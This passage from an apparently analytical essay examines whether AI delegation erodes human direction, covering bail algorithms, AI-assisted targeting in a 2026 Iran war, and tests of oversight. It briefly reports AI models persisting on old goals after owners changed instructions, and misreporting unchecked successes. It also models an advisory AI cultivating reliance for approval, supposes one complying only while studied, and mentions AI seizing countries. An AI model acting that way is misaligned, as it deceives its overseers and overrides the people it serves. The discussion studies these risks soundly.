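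A state that loses a war can lose everything, but wars of conquest have been rare since 1945, and with only about 200 states, luck would outweigh any small advantage. States can also imitate each other without anyone being defeated. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that calls for a halt to the most advanced AI, argues that countries join the AI race because they fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage. In the two-type model this counts as switching, so it could happen quickly even if AI had not yet improved any government's results.

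The advantage of delegating a decision to software depends on how quickly the decision must be made. A planning office loses little by taking an extra week over a building permit, but a ship's crew that needs a minute to approve an interceptor cannot stop a missile that arrives in thirty seconds. The crew has to authorise the software in advance, as navies have done with some missile defences for decades. A captain who decides when to switch such a system on still directs it. Competition should therefore favour delegation weakly in most of government and very strongly in the few tasks that are too fast for people.

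### Judges and caseworkers

Bail judges can keep their jobs for a long time while doing worse than an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where a program scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges overruled the program in 18 percent of cases, rejecting about 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

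A judge who releases more people than the program would may just be willing to accept more risk, so her extra releases aren't necessarily mistakes. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. Defendants in jail can't miss a court date, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They took each judge's view of how many people to release as given and measured only how well she picked them. The experiments in firms did not separate goals from skill in this way.

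On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the program when they overruled it, and the overrides of nearly seven in ten were no better than random. The remaining tenth, who did better than the program, said in a survey that they gave more weight to matters the program did not record, such as mental health, addiction and money. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to events, detaining more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

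The two groups of judges had similar years of experience. If poor overrides ended careers, the better judges should have served longer, so selection seems to have had little effect in this court.

By contrast, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that showing a judge the risk scores did not make bail decisions more accurate in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They also found that replacing the judge with the scores or with a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The effect of an official's veto on accuracy evidently varies between courts that do the same job.

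Whether an override is stricter or more lenient can matter too. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers chose stricter supervision than the risk score recommended. But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending by almost anyone, so this is only weak evidence that the officers knew something the score didn't reflect.

Unlike Ruth, who bears her losses whoever caused them, an official may also switch to following the AI because it protects her career, even if it does nothing for the public. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This pattern fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the program made it too. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment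 in the Hands of Humans* that felony sentences also moved with risk scores.

In some government offices, human review comes close to mere approval of a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Such a low rate could mean that the program was accurate or that the clerks had stopped checking its results. The government later dropped the scheme because Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it in 2018, not because of its results.

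### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

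Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages into a single picture. It can list possible targets, rank them, and suggest which unit and which weapons to use. Klare writes that after a strike it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Commanders still approve each strike, but *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan) reports that Palantir's customers can automate parts of the process until approval is the only human step. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

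Officers had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many people worked at once and analysts had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, nevertheless told O'Connor that the time people have to review each target is "exceedingly small". He fears that commanders keep the right to decide but lose real control over what they hit, as Aghion and Tirole's model of the hurried boss would predict.

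It is less clear that the speed helped the United States win. By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. If so, selection through budgets conflicts with selection through war, because armed forces can get funding for the number of targets they hit but win only by achieving their aims. Elections may also select against speed. President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses on November 3, although voters had many reasons to dislike it besides the software.

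### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by November 26, so the explanations so far come mostly from unnamed officials.

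Nearly all the explanations begin with outdated information. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed it as a military site, although satellite images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance. The explanations differ over why nobody corrected the records and what part the software played.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blame the human analysts who compiled the target list over many years. According to this account, people had selected the site in advance as a fixed target, and AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

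The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the entry.

CNN's sources put more blame on decisions made shortly before the attack. They said that officials ignored the targeting platform's repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the software worked in this respect, but people overrode it.

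Bloomberg's account gives Maven the largest role. Its sources, cited by EconoTimes, said that Maven recommended the school as one of the sites for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Even this account does not suggest that software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

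These accounts are compatible. People let the records go out of date, Maven passed the error on, and the people who could have caught it were hurrying, trusted the system or no longer had the job. Whether they would have checked more carefully without Maven is still disputed, and only the Pentagon's findings could settle that.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said American forces "never target civilians". The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If Hegseth is right about what commanders wanted, the person who approved the strike got the opposite of what they wanted. The commanders had the final say but did not direct the outcome, so keeping a human in the process is not enough to preserve direction.

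Competition with Iran is a poor explanation for the missing check, because a school does not move and staff could have looked at it again in the weeks before the war without slowing any attack. Premise 3 would apply fully to a mobile missile launcher, which might escape during the same check.

Rivalry also did not stop the military from expanding both AI and human review later, in the middle of a war. Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven now checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and commanders have stronger procedures for rechecking planned targets before they authorise a strike. Voters had less information, however. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the investigation until after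 the midterm elections.

### Kings who kept the title

Kulveit's example of taxes collected in the British king's name also suggests that a ruler can have formal power without real power. Kulveit notes in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that in the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Later kings lost both powers but kept the title. A president whose AI drafts every law might similarly lose real power while remaining in office.

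The commenter who replied that kings lost their powers through revolt, or the fear of it, says the equivalent for AI would be AIs seizing some countries by force and other governments then surrendering peacefully. This is a more familiar fear about AI than gradual delegation. Another commenter doubts that kings were so powerful to begin with, because medieval kings depended on their nobles and claimed more power than they had.

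British history supports the reply on taxation. Charles I collected customs duties that Parliament had not granted, and the dispute over them helped to cause the civil war that ended his reign. After James II fled in 1688, the Bill of Rights made it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent.

Other powers disappeared in a way closer to what Kulveit describes. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, though no law has ever abolished the veto. George I stopped attending cabinet meetings, leaving ministers to run them. In 1760 George III handed over the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment. Those lands still belong to the monarch in right of the Crown, but the king can't sell or manage them, which is almost pure ownership without direction. William IV tried to take a power back in 1834 by dismissing the government and appointing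 Robert Peel, but Peel failed to win a majority, and the old prime minister returned within months.

So kings lost their most important power to force first, then lost most of the rest through delegation over the next century and a half, when everyone knew what a king who resisted might face. This is weak evidence that delegation alone can depose a ruler, but better evidence for premise 4, because William still had the legal right to choose ministers and could no longer use it as he wished.

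Competition between states may have helped as well. In 1989 the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that lenders trusted the government more once Parliament controlled its money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the borrowing paid for a war against France. On this account, limiting the king's power made the state stronger. Other economic historians object that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades. The case also differs from delegating to an AI with no ambition for power, because the members of Parliament who gained power wanted it and had fought for it.

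Persuasion may also have mattered. The commenter who stressed revolt adds that the best writers were mostly commoners, and that the French court read Voltaire partly because nobody equally witty was defending the aristocracy. AI could make witty writing easy for everyone to produce. The commenter thinks that people who want humans to stay in charge might need only 1 percent of the resources spent on such writing to match the appeal of what the other 99 percent produces.

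### Laws and agreements that keep people in charge

Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder to comply by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

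The EU's AI Act goes further. For high-risk uses such as policing, courts and public benefits, it requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for most such uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also exempts military systems, where the pressure to decide quickly is greatest.

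Britain wants an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for one on November 30, 2026, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, but this is still a proposal. The two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, have already made a narrower commitment. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to check compliance.

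Governments are better placed than firms to restrain the use of AI, because a handful of them could bind every firm under their control at once. When Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI, as Klare describes. Anthropic's restraint mostly created an opening for its rivals. If rival states all bore the same burden of review, it would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

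Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and argues that they could enforce the cap because only a few companies make the specialised chips. A great advantage of this approach is that inspectors can count chips. But the cap would slow AI down without showing whether a minister had read what she signed, and governments would have to keep lowering it as software became more efficient.

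A limit on delegation itself is harder to check. A rule that a human must approve every strike would have been satisfied at Minab. To make approval meaningful, an agreement would need to cover things such as a minimum review time, reviewers with their own sources of information, and records that the other side's inspectors could sample. It would also need exceptions for decisions like missile defence, and governments could use each exception to hide wider delegation.

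Inspection wouldn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of two powers, keeping the agreement was worth 3 a year to each, cheating 5, and the aftermath 1. Suppose now that a power can cheat in secret and goes on gaining 5 until the other finds out. If *δ* is the weight a power gives to next year's gain relative to this year's, keeping the agreement pays as long as the yearly chance of discovery is at least

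(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

For a patient government with *δ* = 0.9, that is 11 percent. For one with *δ* = 0.6, perhaps because it faces an election, it is 67 percent. But if a year's head start could decide the contest, inspectors would have to catch the breach while it was still being prepared.

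## Tests that could confirm or refute the argument

There is little evidence today on whether people still direct an economy. Share registers record who owns a company and surveys of AI adoption record who uses AI, but neither shows whose wishes shape what the company does. The same share registers are compatible with the argument about ownership without direction and with at least four rival arguments.

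| Hypothesis | Human share | Share of capital with a directing owner | Growth gap | When an owner's wishes change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for full delegation | Stays near 100 percent | Falls slowly at first, because delegated capital grows faster | Positive and lasting | Delegated assets barely respond |
| Adoption for convenience | Stays near 100 percent | Can fall fast from the start, because owners switch | Zero or even negative | Delegated assets barely respond |
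| Faithful delegation | Stays near 100 percent | Holds, even if few owners decide anything in person | Any size | Assets follow quickly and cheaply |
| Concentration of direction in a few people | Stays near 100 percent | Most owners stop directing, while a few direct other people's capital too | Any size | Assets follow the few and ignore other owners |
| Leakage to AI | Legal titles stay near 100 percent, but people can use less of the wealth | Falls if the total includes what AI systems keep | Looks smaller than it is if the accounts omit what AI systems keep | The leaked wealth does not respond |

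The growth gap helps to distinguish selection from convenience, since owners who delegate to save effort won't necessarily grow faster. Only the response to owners' wishes can distinguish selection from faithful delegation, because the growth gap could be just as large under either. Detecting concentration requires separate counts of owners and capital, and detecting leakage requires auditors who can find money that no owner knows about.

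### Removing the owner

If an owner directs her firm, the firm should change when she suddenly can't take part. Deaths and illnesses make a good test because most have causes unrelated to the business.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared Danish firms' performance in years when the chief executive was hospitalised with their performance under the same executive in other years. The data cover nearly 13,000 firms between 1996 and 2012, according to INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school. A stay of five to seven days cut profitability by 7 percent that year, and a stay of ten days or more lowered the return on assets by one percentage point. The effects were larger in growing firms and family-controlled ones. Illness among other senior executives had no similar effect.

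A failing business might make its chief executive ill, rather than the other way round. To address this, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier version of the study, uses how often each medical condition leads to a long hospital stay nationally, which no single firm's troubles can affect, and still finds the losses.

These chief executives may or may not have owned their firms. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied owners. Among 16,127 young Norwegian companies that began with a majority owner and at least one employee, 205 had lost that owner to death by the end of 2010. They matched each of these with a similar company founded in the same year. The death reduced a company's chance of survival by about 25 percent. Four or five years later, the companies that had lost their owner, including those that had closed,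 showed no sign of catching up with the others. Deaths of founders who ran their companies did more damage than deaths of other chief executives, so the disruption of changing leaders can't explain the whole effect.

The effect did not appear in the largest fifth of companies, those with more than eight employees. But the published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), uses nearly 1,500 deaths and reports that sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60 percent on average. It also counts anyone who held at least 10 percent of the shares at the start, so some of them could never have directed the company alone.

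Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the idea to countries. They compared economic growth before and after 57 national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, leaving out assassinations because an economic crisis might provoke one. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies.

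Their method suits owners well because it looks for any unusual change, good or bad. For each death, they take average growth in the *T* years afterwards minus average growth in the *T* years before, square the difference, and divide by the value they would expect from ordinary fluctuations. The average of these ratios should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. If leaders do matter, its expected value is

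1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*σ*²,

where *θ* is the effect on growth of a one-standard-deviation difference between leaders, *σ* is the usual variation in yearly growth, and *ρ* is the correlation between a leader and the successor.

Suppose a firm's growth usually varies by 4 points from year to year, owners differ in their effect on it by 1.5 points, and researchers compare five years on each side of a death. If heirs resemble owners no more than strangers do, the ratio averages 1.70, and researchers need about 17 deaths for an even chance of detecting the effect. If heirs are very similar to owners (*ρ* = 0.8), the ratio averages 1.14, and they need about 300 deaths for the same chance. Clara's firm could therefore look undirected simply because her daughter wants the same things she did.

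To use this test on AI, researchers would need death and hospital records, a record of who had the final say beforehand, and details of each firm's business, such as its customers and cargo. Profits alone wouldn't be enough. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), an earlier study that used deaths, found that performance fell after chief executives died but not after board members did. Losing someone who mainly checks decisions, as Ruth does, could therefore have no visible effect on profit.

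Researchers could then compare the changes in reviewed firms with those in fully delegated ones. If the argument is right, Ruth's firm should change after her death and Clara's should not. If the delegated firms changed just as much, and in the ways their new owners wanted, that would count against premise 5. Finding no change would prove much less, because a faithful AI would run the firm as Clara wished while she was in hospital. Even a change can mislead, since heirs may have to sell trucks to pay inheritance tax, or the dead owner may have supplied skill and contacts rather than direction.

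### Changing what the owner wants

A change in Clara's wishes can show whether an AI is faithful or indifferent, which her illness can't. Researchers have already run small versions of this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximise profit while managing a simulated share portfolio for fifteen rounds. They then changed the instructions to minimising carbon emissions for the next ten rounds, while giving the models simulated news and messages that favoured profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

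In another experiment, models took over a portfolio from a weaker AI and had to switch its goal from low emissions back to profit. Most of them recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell the old ones. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who designed the simulation, score these failures separately in *Technical Report* (2025), with one score for buying the wrong shares and another for failing to sell them. The distinction matters for real firms too. Clara's AI, for example, might sign no new cattle contracts but go on fulfilling the old ones for ten years.

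Researchers could ask several hundred real owners to each name two changes they would be equally happy to make, such as giving up cattle or giving up tobacco. A coin toss would decide which change each owner requests. If firms asked to give up cattle cut that business by 70 percent, and firms asked to give up tobacco cut their cattle business by 20 percent anyway, the request accounts for 50 percentage points of the cut. Researchers could repeat the measurement after a month, a year and three years.

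Researchers would also record the cost of the change. Ruth would lose money by ending contracts early too, so only the extra cost in Clara's firm counts, such as the cost of replacing an AI that refused to comply. Another version of the test could leave out the instruction. Owners would describe their new wishes in a document that the AI can read, and researchers would see whether it acts on them. An AI that obeys every order but never checks whether the owner has changed her mind would fail this version. This matters because Clara may never give another order under full delegation.

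If requests chosen by coin toss took effect as quickly and cheaply in fully delegated assets as in reviewed ones, premise 5 would fail, however fast delegation spread. The requests would have to cost the firm some money, because an AI that cared only about profit would carry out profitable requests anyway. The AIs should also have run their firms for years, since a newly started AI may behave differently. Menon and colleagues found that models which resisted pressure when starting afresh often copied the drift in records left by a weaker model. An AI that recognised it was being studied might comply only until the study ended.

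### Separating growth from switching

If delegated assets did ignore their owners' wishes, owners would no longer be directing them, but competition might not be the reason. In the two-type model, the same decline can happen just because owners switch types. Researchers could distinguish these causes by following each owner's capital over time.

| Owners | Capital at the start | Capital at the end | Growth |
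|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final say throughout | 50 | 52 | 4 percent |
| Switch to full delegation | 30 | 33 | 10 percent |
| Delegate fully throughout | 20 | 25 | 25 percent |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 10 percent |

Directing owners start with 80 percent of all capital and end with 52 out of 110, or 47.3 percent. If no owner had changed habits and all the capital had still grown as it did, directing owners would have ended with 85 out of 110, or 77.3 percent. Selection therefore explains 2.7 points of the fall. The other 30 points come from owners who stopped directing, who end with 33 out of 110.

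The general formula is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to separate selection from changes within individuals. If owner *i* starts with a share *q* of all capital, which grows by a factor *w* while total capital grows by a factor *W*, the change in the directing share is

Σ *q*(*w*/*W* − 1)*d* + Σ *q*(*w*/*W*)(*d*′ − *d*),

where *d* is 1 if the owner directs at the start and 0 if not, and *d*′ is the same for the end. The first sum is selection and the second is switching.

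In the example it makes no difference when the owners switched, because their capital grew at the same rate as the total. If their capital had grown to 36 instead of 33, selection would explain 2.1 points of the fall if they switched at the end of the period, but 4.0 points if they switched at the beginning. Researchers therefore need to know when owners switched. They also need to follow people rather than firms. If Ruth sells her firm and buys shares in Clara's, a record of firms shows that a business disappeared, but not that Ruth's capital switched. Norway taxes wealth and so has yearly records of what its residents own, but these don't show who has the final say.

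Competition could still explain part of the 30 points, because some owners may have switched when they saw their rivals getting ahead. Researchers could check this by studying owners who face little competition, such as the owner of the only trucking firm on an island. If these owners switch as often as everyone else, convenience is the better explanation. If the selection term also stayed near zero for a decade, that would seriously weaken the argument as an account of selection.

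A large selection term wouldn't prove that reviewing AI decisions is expensive, because owners who delegate might have started with better firms or spent less. A one-year rise in the share prices of AI-run companies could also look like faster growth, even if the companies had produced nothing extra.

### Reading the records of review

The software that owners use to approve decisions could show who really has the final say. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends logging how long reviewers spend on each decision, how many they approve per hour and how often they override the AI. It also recommends planting errors and counting how many of them the reviewers catch.

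Suppose Ruth approves 200 decisions in two hours every Friday, or one every 36 seconds, and overrides only one. That could mean her AI is excellent, or that she has stopped reading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's known error rate. If nobody knows that rate, a tester can plant errors among the decisions and count how many Ruth catches. If she catches two of ten planted errors and one real one, she is catching about a fifth of the errors, so there were probably about five real ones and she missed four.

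Asking Ruth how closely she reads wouldn't be a conclusive test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

The log should also record why a reviewer stepped in. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a format that distinguishes improving the AI's decision from replacing it. Even a replacement may only correct a mistake about how to reach the owner's goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 cases in which people interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of these cases. They changed the task's requirements, which is the closest equivalent to an owner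 changing her wishes, in only 5 percent.

A log of approvals alone could make users seem less involved than they are. Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were still watching the agent even though they had stopped checking each step.

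An override matters only if it changes what happens, so someone would have to check later whether the AI had replaced a cancelled cattle contract with a similar one for another customer. If Ruth overrides 2 percent of decisions and the AI later makes a similar decision in half of those cases, her effective override rate is 1 percent.

Premise 3 would look weak if review took less time and caused less delay each year while reviewers still caught planted errors and their overrides held. If owners approved everything within seconds and missed most of the planted errors, premise 3 would stand for now, but many owners who seem to keep the final say would not be using it to direct.

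These records have weaknesses. A reviewer who leaves a window open over lunch will appear to have thought carefully, and reviewers who expect planted errors may read more carefully than usual. An empty log also doesn't show that Clara has no influence, since her AI might follow her wishes without a review. The AI under review shouldn't keep the log, because the healthcare system that Ferris and Bonilla studied often reported successes it had not checked.

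### Advice that changes the owner

An AI that advises an owner may change how she decides, and perhaps what she wants. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August, models an AI that can do nothing except give advice. The fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice is *ε*. After each message it becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver's goals have not changed.

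Oberman's index of disempowerment starts from what the person could have achieved without the AI at the outset, and subtracts what she can achieve now. The difference has three parts:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit.

Displacement is what a person has lost because past advice led her into worse circumstances. The lost guarantee is how much less she could be sure of getting if the adviser turned against her. The credit is how much better the actual adviser treats her than that worst case. In Oberman's simplest example, displacement is zero and a person with *ε* = 0.3 has lost 30 percent of what she could guarantee herself. If the adviser always recommended what she already wanted, the credit would equal that loss and the index would be zero.

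An AI rewarded for approval can gain by making people rely on it. In the same example, a message that builds reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and adds 0.01 in every later round, with each round worth 5 percent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains are worth 0.097, so the plain answer is better. In a session of 16, they are worth 0.102, so building reliance is better. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes this incentive, and capping *ε* limits how much of the guarantee is lost, but neither reverses the displacement that has already happened.

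A firm could estimate *ε* by having its AI recommend one of two equally good options at random, with the owner's prior agreement. If Ruth chooses a depot site 80 percent of the time when the AI recommends it and 20 percent when the AI recommends the other, *ε* is 0.6. That probably overstates her reliance, because she loses nothing by following advice when the options are equally good. A stricter test would include some recommendations that conflict with wishes she had written down earlier.

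The index leaves out changes in what a person wants, which Oberman reserves for future work. This omission is serious for owners because if an AI persuaded Clara to want whatever it was going to do anyway, her firm's decisions would match her wishes perfectly even though her wishes had not guided them.

If Clara wrote down her wishes each year before consulting the AI, the records would help show how far she and the firm had each moved. Suppose that in January she wants no cattle business, and cattle make up 30 percent of her firm's work. By December she is content with 20 percent, and the firm has cut cattle to that level. They now agree, but she has moved 20 points and the firm only 10. She may have had good reasons to change her mind, so one case proves little. Researchers could randomly assign owners to AI advisers from different developers and see whether the owners' wishes drift towards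 what each adviser favours. If they do, even a firm that responds to every new wish may be under less human direction than it seems.

### Relaxing review in stages

A firm that measures its reviews can choose an arrangement between Ruth's and Clara's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as AI agents prove reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) offers a more formal method, called READY, which finds the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen standard of reliability, then tests that policy on cases it has not used before.

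Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that READY compared two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. Ruth could cut her reviews by about a quarter by choosing the second system.

Ruth could also concentrate on the decisions where her review is worth most. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends recording results before and after correction at each point where a firm delegates, and sending scarce reviewers where they improve results most. Suppose a changed route has a 2 percent chance of being a $500 mistake, and Ruth would catch half of such mistakes. Reviewing it would save $5 on average, which is less than the $20 her time costs. If a new depot has a 5 percent chance of being a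 $2 million mistake, the same catch rate would save $50,000 on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of choice, and advises firms to audit a sample of the decisions on which people and AI agreed.

For decisions that can't wait for a person, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that the AI act alone only within limits a person has set in advance, and only if the firm can reverse the action in time.

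Less practice may make reviewers worse at the decisions that remain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills and attention that review depends on, and that constant approval requests tire people until they stop reading them. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills. Reid and colleagues would also limit each reviewer's workload. These measures cost money every year, which counts in favour of premise 3.

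Reliability scores also don't measure whether the goal is still right. An AI could go five years without a mistake while Ruth's opinion of the cattle trade changed completely. Even if she reviewed very few decisions, she could set aside a day each year to decide what the firm is for.

A firm could directly measure the cost of review, which the trials of AI-run businesses have not done, by ending its reviews in stages. A company with forty similar depots could stop weekly review at ten randomly chosen depots each quarter until ten remained, then keep reviewing those for several years. If the unreviewed depots earned a higher return on their capital every year, the cost of review would recur, as premise 3 requires. If their advantage disappeared after the first year because people at the other depots had learnt which decisions they could safely skip, the cost would be mostly a one-off.
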